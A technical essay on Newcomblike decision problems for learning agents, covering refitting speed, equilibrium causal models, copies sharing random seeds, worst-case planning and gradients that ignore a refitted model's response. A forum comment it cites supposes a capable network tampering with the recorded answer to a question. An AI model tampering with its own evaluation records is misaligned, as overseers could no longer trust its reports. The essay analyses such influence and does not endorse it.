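Refitting speed can matter even to an agent with no explicit discount factor, such as one that tries each policy for a while and keeps whichever does better. Against the gradual predictor with η = 0.1 and an initial forecast of two-boxing, a ten-round trial of one-boxing averages 3.5, less than the 5 from two-boxing. A 17-round trial averages 5.1 and a 50-round trial averages 8.0. Whether such an agent adopts one-boxing therefore depends on how long its trials are.

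*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) develops this point for a decision-maker whose model scores people, who then change their behaviour to get better scores. Earlier work treats the decision-maker as the leader of a Stackelberg game, with the people replying to each new model. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the relative speed of updating determines who leads. The faster side can finish adjusting between two moves of the slower one, so the slower side leads and has to choose with the other's reaction in mind.

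Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays unchanged for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the company retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, almost all of an email's clicks depend on how the filter reacts to it. The best email is then the one that produces the most lenient retrained filter, so the spammers lead and the filter follows.

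In the payoff example, the agent leads if the predictor adjusts fully before the agent changes its policy again, and the agent then earns 10 by always one-boxing. If the predictor keeps the same forecast while the agent changes its policy many times, the agent follows. It learns to take both boxes, and earns 5 once the predictor forecasts that.

Leading does not always hurt the other side. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a decision-maker who fits a linear regression to people who can shift their measured characteristics by up to a fixed amount to raise their predicted outcome. People shift by the full amount when the decision-maker leads, but by less when they lead themselves, because a larger shift would make the refitted model rely less on those characteristics. With a shift limit of 2 and true coefficients of total size 1, the people's predicted outcome rises on average by 0.5 if they lead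 and 0.4 if they follow. The manipulation adds 0.25 to the decision-maker's error if the people lead and 0.4 if they follow, so both sides prefer the people to lead.

They also cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who sometimes switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage, and came back once fares rose. Like one-boxers, the drivers gave up present income to change how an algorithm would treat them later.

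The theorems in Zrnic and colleagues need a large gap between the two speeds, and the simulations gave the faster side 100 or 200 updates for every update of the slower one. Neither addresses similar speeds, which the condition η > (1 − γ)/γ covers for one simple predictor. The theorems also assume that people eventually do well as measured by the reward they get after the model has reacted. A learner that credits each reward only to its latest action wouldn't meet this assumption.

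Whoever refits the model has their own reasons for choosing a speed. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, compares two ways of updating a model whose predictions affect the data it learns from. "Greedy deploy" releases a new model after every observation, while "lazy deploy" makes many updates on data from the current model before replacing it. Both converge to a stable model if the environment's response is weak enough. In the paper's experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the response was weak and lazy deployment when it was strong. This is plausible because each deployment changes the data, so releasing a model based on one noisy observation does more harm when the response is strong.

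In their setting, as in the basic model in *Performative Prediction*, the environment responds without lag, so an engineer whose environment adapts over weeks can't assume the greedy result applies.

### Fast refitting as a limit

If the model adjusts very quickly, its time steps can be approximated by one equation, "the forecast equals the policy". Economists faced the same choice with simultaneous equations, in which, for example, price depends on quantity and quantity depends on price in the same period. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, interpreted such equations causally by arguing that an underlying chain of causes runs forward in time, and that the simultaneous system either approximates this chain or describes its equilibrium. Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, treated the approximation as a mistake in the model's form, even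 when the lag is short, and studied how it affects statistical estimates.

Franklin Fisher's *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models* (1967) shows when the approximation is sound. It assumes that variables react to one another after a very short interval, while economists see only averages over a much longer one. In the linear case the variables follow *y*(next) = A*y* + *b*, where A is a matrix of reactions. The characteristic roots of A are the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink at each step. As the reaction interval shrinks to zero, the averages satisfy the simultaneous equation *y* = A*y* + *b* if and only if every root has size at most 1 and none equals 1.

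The gradual predictor meets this condition when the agent keeps its policy fixed. On average, each refit shrinks the gap between the forecast and *p* by a factor of 1 − η, which lies between 0 and 1 when η is above zero. With enough refits in each period of observation, the average forecast is *p* and the average reward is 5 + 5*p*. The policy-dependent model of Bell and colleagues is therefore the fast-refitting limit of the unrolled diagram. If η is zero, the factor is 1 and the condition fails, because a model that is never refitted keeps its old forecast.

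Other loops fail the test. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a service that predicts travel times. A forecast of a slow journey keeps drivers away and makes the journey faster, by ε minutes for every minute that the forecast exceeds the usual time. Suppose the usual time is 30 minutes, the first forecast is 40, and each later forecast equals the last journey time. With ε = 0.5, the journey times are 25, 32.5, 28.75 and so on, approaching 30. With ε = 1.2, which is outside the range that the paper allows, they are 18, 44.4 and 12.7, and the swings keep growing. A forecast of 30 would still match the resulting journey time, but this process never settles there. Moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest time makes the swings die out, so slower refitting can make the settled description accurate again.

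Fisher added that a sound simultaneous model should also pass the test after one of its equations is removed and the variable it determined is held fixed. An intervention makes this change, and a system that is stable as a whole may not be stable once one of its variables is held fixed.

### Interventions on a settled model

In the simplest case where the settled model is misleading, the developer stops refitting. One-boxing then still gives up 5 in reward but no longer improves any forecast. A model that gives the reward as a function of the policy alone cannot represent this change because it has no variable for the forecast. Adding that variable fixes the problem here, but it may not be enough in systems with feedback.

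*Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) describes a cylinder of gas under a movable piston with a weight on it, where a heat bath sets the temperature. At rest, the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the piston's height. A causal diagram of these settled relations has arrows from weight to pressure and from pressure to height. If someone pins the piston in place, intervening in the diagram cuts the arrows into height and leaves the pressure depending on the weight alone. In the real cylinder, the pins now carry the load, and the pressure depends on the temperature and the height. Intervening in a diagram of the settled system therefore gives a different result from intervening in the system itself and then letting it settle. If someone instead fixes the force on the underside of the piston, the system may have no settled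 state.

The padding example can behave in the same way. Suppose the reward model's score for padding is 3 minus 0.1 for each percentage point of the text that is padding. Training adds padding while the score is positive and removes it while the score is negative, so the system settles at 30 per cent padding and a score of 0. If raters like long answers more, so that the 3 becomes a 4, it settles at 40 per cent, again with a score of 0. If developers cap padding at 20 per cent with the first group of raters, the score becomes 1, and training would add more padding without the cap. An analyst who sees only settled systems might expect limiting the length of answers to leave the score at 0, because it is 0 at every level of padding they observe. If developers freeze the score at 1 instead of capping padding, training adds padding until something else stops it.

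Dash concludes that causal reasoning from equilibrium models is unsafe, and argues that systems of this kind are common. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, thinks the equilibrium models are not at fault. The free piston and the pinned piston each have their own correct equilibrium model, and a model of one is not defective just because it fails to describe the other. He compares this to a room with a thermostat, where turning on an oven may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later. His point is fair, but a developer deciding whether to impose a cap needs to know which situation the cap will create. The step-by-step model describes both situations, and Weinberger himself derives the two equilibrium models from it.

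The equilibrium equations can still predict the cap's effect correctly. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive a causal model of the equilibrium from equations for how variables change. As *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains, this works only if each equilibrium equation is labelled with the variable it belongs to. In the padding case, "the score is 0" belongs to padding because it comes from the rule by which training changes padding. Capping padding removes that equation and leaves the score at 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, which is correct. The labels come from knowing how the system changes over time, and data from the settled system alone would not supply them.

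*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) treats causal models with loops as appropriate for studying equilibrium behaviour, or when observations are further apart in time than the fastest feedback loop. A car maker that reviews its fleet once a year, while other drivers adjust within weeks, meets this condition and can compare policies by their equilibrium results. An agent that makes hundreds of choices between refits does not. Its next choice depends on the lag before the refit, how many choices the engineers pool and how much it values the rounds after the refit.

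## Predictions made before or during the choice

In the calculations about refitting speed, the agent's choice is recorded, and a later refit changes a later forecast. Some predictors don't need a record. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has the agent's weights, the numbers set in its network by training, and can ask a second copy a question before the agent sees it. In self-play, a common way of training game-playing programs, the opponent is a copy of the agent that chooses at the same moment. Such predictors can be right in the first round, and Demski used this case to argue against Kosoy.

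### What the agent and its copy have in common

Suppose a copy of the agent answers a question at 9.00, its answer becomes the forecast, and the agent chooses at 9.01. In a causal diagram unrolled over time, every arrow out of the choice leads to something after 9.01, so the choice can't affect the forecast. Adding tomorrow's round lets the choice influence more of what happens tomorrow, but still nothing at 9.00. Dividing the minute into seconds doesn't change this, because the arrows between the seconds also run forwards. If the agent and the copy run at the same moment on separate machines, neither affects the other.

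Extending the diagram back to the weights is more useful, with one arrow running from them to the forecast and another to the choice. Cheryl's potassium deficiency similarly caused both her eating the banana and her migraine. But the deficiency only influenced what Cheryl did, whereas the weights are the agent's policy.

The common cause isn't always the weights. A predictor may have the agent's source code, or it may be a separate network that the same company trained on the same data. Engineers can tell these cases apart by changing the agent and checking whether the forecast changes. If they retrain a two-boxing agent to take one box and then copy its weights into the predictor, the forecast changes too. A separate network that shares only the training data would still forecast two-boxing, and engineers would have to change the data and retrain both networks to change that forecast.

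*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, describes Newcomblike problems as ones with "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world". It argues that an agent's control over approximate models of itself, or over similar agents, should drop off sharply as the correlation weakens. In the payoff example, the benefit of replacing constant two-boxing with constant one-boxing falls steadily with accuracy, from a gain of 5 against a perfect copy to a gain of 1 at 80 per cent and a loss of 1 at 70 per cent, but the advice changes abruptly at the 75 per cent threshold.

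*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on causal decision theory, has a general notation for these cases. It calls a part of the environment that depends on the agent's policy a "dependant", and gives each dependant *j* a function F*ⱼ* that turns the agent's policy into the dependant's. For an exact copy, the function returns the policy unchanged. For the predictor of accuracy *a*, it turns *p* into *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). The paper describes the dependence as subjective, so the function can represent the agent's beliefs about a predictor without specifying how the predictor works.

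A defender of the causal account can describe all of this with ordinary causes. If the agent is still training, its choices even affect later forecasts, because each choice earns a reward, the reward changes the weights, and the next copy runs on the new weights. But a choice never affects the current forecast, and its influence on later ones ends when the engineers stop training. The copy's forecasts stay accurate after that, so their accuracy doesn't depend on the agent's choices affecting later forecasts.

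The agent may also be unsure when the predictor acts. If it assigns probability *c* to the forecast being set after the predictor sees the choice, then one-boxing causes an expected gain of 10*c* and gives up a certain 5. A causal decision theorist would therefore one-box when *c* is above one half. With the original amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *c* would only need to be above one in a thousand.

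### A copy with the same random numbers

Many agents choose at random, so a copy with the same weights may choose differently. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. Suppose the agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes one box if the number is below *p*. An independent copy draws its own number, but a synchronised copy uses the agent's seed and draws the same number, so its forecast always matches the agent's choice.

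| | Independent copy | Synchronised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward after taking one box | 10*p* | 10 |
| Average reward after taking both boxes | 5 + 10*p* | 5 |
| Average reward for the policy | 5 + 5*p* | 5 + 5*p* |

The first column is the case that Bell and colleagues study. In the second, a policy averages 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is again 5 + 5*p*. The policy values agree because the reward is 10 for a favourable forecast plus 5 for taking both boxes. Each copy forecasts one-boxing in a share *p* of rounds, and the agent takes both boxes in a share 1 − *p*. The only difference is how favourable forecasts are matched with choices. With a fair coin, both copies give an average reward of 7.5, but the independent copy produces rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 15 equally often, while the synchronised copy produces only 5 and 10.

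An analyst would nevertheless find two-boxing better by 5 in a log of rounds against the independent copy, and one-boxing better by 5 in a log against the synchronised copy.

Policy values can also differ when the reward depends on whether the two choices match. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, the agent gets 2 if it and its opponent both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. An agent that picks each move half the time averages 0.75 against an independent copy and 1.5 against a synchronised one. In the Damascus problem, a coin toss is worth 5 to a traveller if Death knows only the probabilities. If Death also has the traveller's random seed, Death is always in the city the traveller chooses, and every policy is worth 0. This traveller would gain from a physical coin that Death cannot foresee, whereas the agent in the payoff example would not.

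### What exploration measures

A learner that estimates action values must occasionally try each action, and what it learns depends on whether the predictor can foresee these trials. Suppose a learner one-boxes in one round in ten and two-boxes in the rest. If the predictor is a copy of the learner that explores independently, one-boxing earns 1 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so the learner keeps two-boxing. If the copy explores in the same rounds as the learner, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so the learner switches to one-boxing.

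If a predictor has the seed in a share *k* of rounds and draws its own number in the rest, the measured value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is 10*k* − 5, whatever *p* is. A value-based learner then moves towards one-boxing if *k* is above one half and towards two-boxing if it is below. The policy's average is 5 + 5*p* for every *k*, so always one-boxing is the best policy and always two-boxing is the worst. How engineers generate random numbers can therefore decide which of the two the learner ends up with.

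Engineers may write the exploration step as a separate piece of code with its own random numbers, and give the predictor a copy of the network without that step. If the network currently favours two-boxing, the copy forecasts two-boxing even in the rounds when the agent tries one box, so each of those trials earns 0. The learner would then estimate that one-boxing is worthless. *Embedded Agency* recommends exploration for a related problem, in which an agent knows its own program and may therefore know its action before it acts. Exploration keeps the agent uncertain about its action and bases its expectations on experience, but that experience can be misleading when the predictor leaves out the exploration step.

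Bell and colleagues remark that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, provided the agent can't randomise in a way that the environment can't predict. The synchronised copy shows why this condition is needed. Its rewards are 10 for one box and 5 for both under every policy, so a decision process with one state, which lists rewards by action and contains no forecast, describes every average the learner will see. But if an engineer lets the copy answer first and then chooses for the agent by tossing a physical coin, the process gives the wrong values. One-boxing now averages 10*q* and two-boxing 10*q* + 5, where *q* is the share of favourable forecasts.

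Bell and colleagues think their version, where the predictor has only the probability of each action, is more realistic for AI. They argue that an AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code can predict how often it will take each action. This is plausible for an outsider who has the code but no access to the running program. A company that runs both the agent and the predictor could also have the seed for the agent's random numbers. An agent that always takes its most probable action uses no random numbers, so a copy without the seed behaves the same as a copy with it.

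Learners that score whole policies avoid the difficulty, because they measure 5 + 5*p* in either case. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. They also mention methods that learn a function from policies to expected reward. These would in principle avoid the failures of value-based learners, but they say it remains to be seen how practical these methods are.

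### Environments that simulate the agent

In the "extended environments" of Alexander and colleagues, the environment receives a program that creates untrained copies of the agent. It can train a copy on any history, real or invented, and base the real agent's reward on what the copy does. One environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. It trains a copy on the agent's real history with every reward changed to zero, then rewards the agent for acting as the copy does.

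Their Tempting Button environment resembles Newcomb's problem more closely. In a quarter of rounds there is a button, and the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it. In the other rounds there is no button and the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes and +1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes with probability *r* averages 0.5 − *r* per round. Pushing is better by 2 whenever there is a button, but an agent that always pushes averages −0.5, compared with +0.5 for one that never does.

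Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this problem for 100,000 steps each, with five seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47 and A2C −0.50. By the formula, agents with those scores push the button at least 95 per cent of the time. PPO averaged −0.24, which corresponds to pushing about three times in four. The copies learn from the same experience as the agent, so pushing the button leads to later penalties by making the copies more likely to push as well. The learners received those penalties only in rooms without a button, after unrelated actions.

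Simulating the agent differs from rewinding the world because a simulation leaves the agent's memory alone. If an environment let the agent act, returned everything else to an earlier state and then gave it a different situation, the agent would remember the first attempt and might act differently because of it. Simulation requires that a copy with the same training acts as the agent would. Alexander and colleagues call such agents "semi-deterministic", and suggest achieving this with a read-only pool of random numbers that all copies share, which makes them synchronised copies. They also note that their framework covers the Newcomblike decision processes of Bell and colleagues.

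Their most informative result for the dispute about retraining concerns a wrapper they call the "reality check". The wrapped agent checks whether it would have taken every past action in the history it has been given. If so, it acts as usual, and if not, it repeats one fixed action from then on. A real history always passes the check, so in an ordinary environment the wrapped and unwrapped agents behave identically. But some extended environments train copies of the agent on histories that the agent would never have produced, and there the wrapped copy repeats the fixed action.

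The wrapper raised the average score of all four algorithms on 25 environments and their reward-reversed versions. PPO's score rose most, from 0.07 to 0.33, and DQN's rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The wrapper did not change how the agent responded to real histories, so a model fitted to a log of those responses would have no basis for treating the wrapped agent differently. The environments responded to what the agent would have done in situations that never occurred. This is literally policy dependence, and it requires a predictor with access to the agent itself.

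Alexander and colleagues' claim that the scores measure "self-reflection" is harder to accept. A crude rule got the best score, 0.76, by taking the first action that has never led to punishment after the current observation. They attribute this to the simplicity of their library. They also concede that one could design environments in which the wrapper does worse, and they only conjecture that it helps on average.

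### Logical time

Demski has proposed a way to treat even a one-off meeting with such a predictor as part of a series. He uses "logical time" to mean the order in which one conclusion depends on another. For example, a chess player might imagine moving her bishop, see that she would lose, and leave it where it is, so that her real game depends on the imagined one. Demski claims that in logical time all games are iterated. An agent in a one-off game can work through smaller versions of it, including the same game with less time for both players to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. Two agents that reason like this could play tit-for-tat in a single prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating because the other cooperated in the smaller version.

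By this idea, a predictor that simulates the agent in the payoff example resembles the one that repeats the last choice. Suppose the predictor can't run the agent for its full thinking time, so it runs the agent for a tenth of that time and forecasts whatever comes out. The forecast then copies the result of the short run, just as the other predictor copies the choice from the previous round.

The analogy breaks down because the rewards are distributed differently. Against the predictor that repeats the last choice, an agent that one-boxes gives up 5 now and gains 10 itself in the next round. Here the short run earns nothing, and no later forecast copies the full run. If the short run has one-boxed, the full run gets 15 by taking both boxes and 10 by taking one. One-boxing is the better choice only if a single rule governs both runs and the agent evaluates that rule. Evaluating the rule means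 setting the policy wherever the program runs, which is the intervention that makes functional decision theory cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Demski accepts that logical time adds nothing formally to the idea of logical causation, and offers it as an informal aid to intuition.

Two players may imagine different series of smaller games. Repeated games also have very many equilibria, including some in which the players nearly always defect, as Demski himself points out. Treating a one-off game as repeated therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. A short run can also give the wrong answer, because the agent may change its mind with more time to think.

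### Scoring a policy by its worst case

An agent may not know whether its predictor has its weights, its seed or only a rough imitation of it. Infra-Bayesianism, the worst-case theory behind Aryal and colleagues' agent, is one way to plan without knowing this. The agent calculates each policy's expected reward under every model it considers possible, scores the policy by the lowest result, and follows the policy with the highest score.

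Aryal and colleagues illustrate the rule with a choice between two arms of a gambling machine. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, because that guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4.

The set of models may depend on the policy, which makes a predictor simple to represent. The hypothesis "a copy of me makes the forecast" becomes a model in which the forecast is favourable with probability *p*. The model doesn't need an arrow from the action to the forecast, and a policy's score is the same whether or not the copy has the seed.

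The worst-case rule matters when the predictor's quality is unknown. Suppose the agent thinks that the accuracy could be 0.6 or 1. With the payoffs used here, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always take one box | 6 | 10 | 6 |

An infra-Bayesian agent would toss the coin. The coin makes a favourable forecast as likely as an unfavourable one at any accuracy, so the agent's average reward doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. An agent that gave each accuracy a probability of one half would take one box and expect a reward of 8. More generally, if the possible accuracies fill a range, the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box when the whole range is above 0.75, takes both boxes when the whole range is below it, and tosses the coin otherwise.

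The theory also has an update rule that suits predictors whose forecast the agent can see. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the possibilities that an observation has ruled out, whereas the infra-Bayesian update adds their expected reward to the score as a fixed sum. In the earlier case, a predictor forecasts with 90 per cent accuracy what the agent would do on seeing a favourable forecast. After a favourable forecast, the plan to take one box scores 0.9 × 10 for the branch that happened plus 0.1 × 5 for the one that didn't, or 9.5. The plan to take both boxes scores 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5, or 6. The plans had the same values before the forecast, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan, provided any later rescaling treats all plans alike. An ordinary Bayesian agent would compare 10 with 15 and take both boxes.

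Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment used less of the theory than this, because the agent already knew the predictor's accuracy. They approximated the range of possible policies with a finite list. At each step the agent drew an action from the best policy on the list and passed the policy and the action to the environment. The agent's reward and rate of one-boxing, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the best possible values at each accuracy they plotted.

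Aryal and colleagues write that the agent picks the right action for the correct reason, unlike evidential decision theory, which one-boxes while misrepresenting the causes. The experiment doesn't support that contrast, because both theories recommend one box and the agent's own model is a formula that maps *p* to the forecast, with no causal structure.

Another experiment shows a benefit and a drawback of planning for the worst case. One of two arms might carry a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds had this trap and a Bayesian agent assumed that only 1 per cent did, its catastrophe rate was 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The workshop paper covers problems with a finite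 number of outcomes, a single state and a small set of hypotheses. It leaves planning over several steps, which an agent facing repeated refits would need, for later work.

### Inflation and rational expectations

Decades ago, economists encountered the difference between forecasts based on past behaviour and forecasts based on knowledge of the policy. A government wants low unemployment and low inflation, but inflation lowers unemployment only if it is higher than the public expected when setting wages and prices. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *The Credibility Problem* sets out a standard model in which unemployment is 5 − (*y* − *x*), where *y* is inflation and *x* is the inflation that the public expects. The government's payoff is minus half the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation.

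| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets inflation to 0 | −12.5 | −50 |
| Government sets the inflation that is best given what the public expects | −6.25 | −25 |

The government does better in the second row whatever the public expects, and better still if the public expects no inflation. The four payoffs are ranked in the same order as those in the payoff example, with zero inflation corresponding to one-boxing. If the government can commit itself before the public forms its expectations, it chooses zero and gets −12.5. If it chooses afterwards, it sets inflation to 5, which the public foresees, and the government gets −25.

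Two theories of how the public forms expectations lead to different advice. Under adaptive expectations, the forecast moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest inflation rate each period. This is the gradual predictor from the discussion of refitting speed. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Expectations and the Phelps Problem* works out a government's best plan when expected inflation starts at 12 per cent, the fraction is 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.96. In the first period the government cuts inflation to 4.4 per cent, and unemployment jumps from 5 to 12.6 per cent. After 20 periods unemployment is back to about 5 per cent and inflation is 0.7 per cent. Without discounting, the government would eventually bring inflation to zero.

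Discounting leaves some inflation in place permanently. If the forecast closes a fraction η of its gap from actual inflation each period and the discount factor is γ, inflation settles at 5(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − η)). This is about 0.6 per cent at η = 0.3 and 1.5 per cent at η = 0.1. In the payoff example, a small change in η could switch the agent from never one-boxing to always one-boxing, but the government can choose any level of inflation, so its choice changes gradually with η. The speed of adjustment still matters in practice. According to QuantEcon, people in the late 1970s used models with slowly adjusting expectations to argue against reducing inflation at all.

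Under rational expectations, the public uses more than past inflation to make its forecast. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* describes this as the assumption that people's decisions tend to take into account all available information that bears on their consequences, including knowledge of government policy. If the public understands and believes a new policy of zero inflation, its forecast falls to zero before the government acts, and unemployment stays at 5 per cent. This removes the first-period jump in unemployment and the corresponding wait for a one-boxer whose predictor has to learn from a log.

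*Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) has the subtitle "an application of Newcomb's problem", and Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations a perfect practical example of the problem. The public cannot run a copy of the government, so it has to infer the policy from laws, speeches, incentives and the government's record. Its forecast can therefore respond to a change of policy only as far as the change shows up in those sources.

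A government that keeps choosing its best inflation rate against current expectations ends up where a value-based learner does. If inflation starts at zero and the public always expects last period's rate, the government chooses 2.5 per cent, then 3.75, then about 4.4, and approaches 5. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) calls such a policy consistent, because it is best at each point given the current situation, but suboptimal. In their account, the policymaker does not consider how the policy rule affects other people's decision rules.

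The forum post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* goes further and equates the two problems. It argues that the answer depends on when one asks the question. Before the prediction one should commit to one-boxing, but at the moment of choice one wants both boxes. A reader objected that this leaves open which program to give an AI, since a program that takes the best action at each moment does badly in Newcomblike problems. The post's distinction answers part of the objection, because a developer who chooses the program before anyone copies the weights is asking the earlier question, and even causal decision theorists favour a one-boxing program at that point. It gives no answer for an agent that is already running and can still reconsider after the copy has made its forecast.

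## Training signals that ignore the refitted model's response

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps along the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the reward fastest and the rate of increase. If the reward also depends on a model that engineers refit to the network's behaviour, the code usually treats that model as a constant. Sometimes it does so through an explicit instruction, a stop-gradient, but more often the omission follows from how the code estimates the gradient. A government makes the same simplification when it picks the best inflation rate given current expectations, although its own choices shape those expectations.

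Researchers disagree about how to describe the influence that the code leaves out. Some call it "acausal" and compare it with the link between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem. Others say it is a path of ordinary causes that the calculation happens to skip.

### Two ways a strategy affects its payoff

*Partial Agency*, a 2019 forum post by Abram Demski, starts from the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Demski writes a player's payoff as a function in which the player's own strategy appears twice, once because the player's moves directly affect the result (the causal channel) and again because the other players know the strategy and react to it (the acausal channel). A player in equilibrium maximises through the causal channel and ignores the acausal one. Demski compares this to a stop-gradient and finds it strange, since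 the other players will react.

The payoff example has this form. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box and *q* the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The average reward is

V(*p*, *q*) = 10*q* + 5(1 − *p*)

If the forecast follows the policy, a change in *p* affects the reward both directly and through *q*:

full gradient = ∂V/∂*p* + ∂V/∂*q* × d*q*/d*p* = −5 + 10 × 1 = +5

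The truncated gradient keeps only the direct term, −5. Each gradient is the same at every *p*, so the result of training doesn't depend on the starting policy. Training on the truncated gradient lowers *p* to 0, where the agent earns 5, while training on the full gradient raises *p* to 1, where it earns 10.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, makes the same division for a full switch from one model to another. "Learning" is the new model's improvement on current data, and "steering" is the further change that comes from altering the data. If an agent switches from always taking both boxes to always taking one, learning contributes −5, because one-boxing earns 0 instead of 5 while the forecast is still unfavourable. Steering contributes +10 once the forecast changes.

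Demski argues that training leaves out the second channel by default. Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer now would make a later question much easier. The gradient on the current question penalises the worse answer. The gradient on the later question rewards the parts of the network that took advantage of the easier question, which may not be the parts that made it easier. In the payoff example, an agent that one-boxes loses 5 in that round, and training credits the 10 it gains in the next round to its action in that next round. Demski allows that a network could still learn the manipulation if the same parts did both, but he expects this to be fragile. Something similar happened with the Q-learners of Krueger and colleagues, which cooperated because they mostly repeated their own actions.

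He does not regard the omission as a fault in a predictor, because a predictor should change its beliefs to fit the world. One that changed the world to fit its beliefs would score better but be less useful. He describes the post as very rough intuitions, and a commenter pointed out that a capable network that ignored later questions might still tamper with the recorded answer to the current one. The reply in the thread agrees that ignoring the future and leaving the world alone are different properties.

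### What the usual estimator measures

The response term can disappear even without an explicit stop-gradient. Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the simplest, estimate the gradient from the agent's own rounds. They multiply each reward by the relative rate at which the probability of the action taken changes as *p* rises, which is 1/*p* for one-boxing and −1/(1 − *p*) for two-boxing.

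Suppose the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, and the predictor makes a separate draw with the same probabilities. One-boxing earns 5 on average and is weighted by 2, while two-boxing earns 10 on average and is weighted by −2. The estimate averages 0.5 × 2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −5, which is the truncated gradient.

The policy's reward is the sum, over actions, of each action's probability times its average reward. By the product rule, the derivative of this sum with respect to *p* has two terms. The change in probabilities contributes −5, and the change in average rewards, which rise by 10 per unit of *p* for both actions, contributes +10. The standard policy gradient theorem includes only the first term, because in a Markov decision process the rewards for an action don't depend on the policy.

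The estimator does count the refitted model's response to the action itself if that response arrives in a round whose reward the estimator credits to the action. The table compares the estimator's average with the true slope of the policy's long-run reward in three undiscounted versions of the payoff example.

| Predictor | Credit for the current round only | Credit for the next round too | Slope of long-run reward |
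|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the agent's last choice | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Has the agent's weights, draws its own random number | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Has the agent's weights and its random seed | +5 | +5 | +5 |

If the predictor repeats the agent's last choice, crediting each choice with the next round's reward as well as its own is enough to recover the full gradient. With a discount factor γ, the estimate is −5 + 10γ, which agrees with the earlier calculation of when one-boxing is the better choice. This works because the estimator adds up rewards that the agent actually received. A Q-learner that adds the same estimate of future reward after either action would still favour two-boxing. If the predictor instead has the agent's weights and draws its own random number, crediting later rounds does not help, because the forecast depends on the agent's probability of one-boxing rather than on the choice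 it makes.

Training a language model against a reward model usually corresponds to the top left entry. The current reward model scores each answer, and training credits the answer with that score alone. The answer's effect on the next reward model changes the scores of later answers, which training does not credit to the earlier answer.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and his co-authors, distinguishes stable solutions from optimal ones. The truncated gradient leads to a stable solution, and the full gradient leads to an optimal one. A stable model has the lowest loss, or error, of any model on the data that results from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment. In the payoff example, with reward in place of loss, always taking both boxes is stable and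 always taking one box is optimal.

Their own example concerns a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Someone observes a feature *X*, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ*X*, where θ is the model's only parameter. The true probability is 0.5 + μ*X* + εθ*X*, so a bolder forecast partly fulfils itself. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Taking μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 gives these results when *X* is +1:

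| Model | Forecast of heads | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model if forecasts had no effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error, but its probabilities are wrong. It exaggerates them because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable. The stable model forecasts the probability that its own forecast produces. Ignoring the response halves the reward of the agent in the payoff example, but it keeps a forecaster's probabilities accurate.

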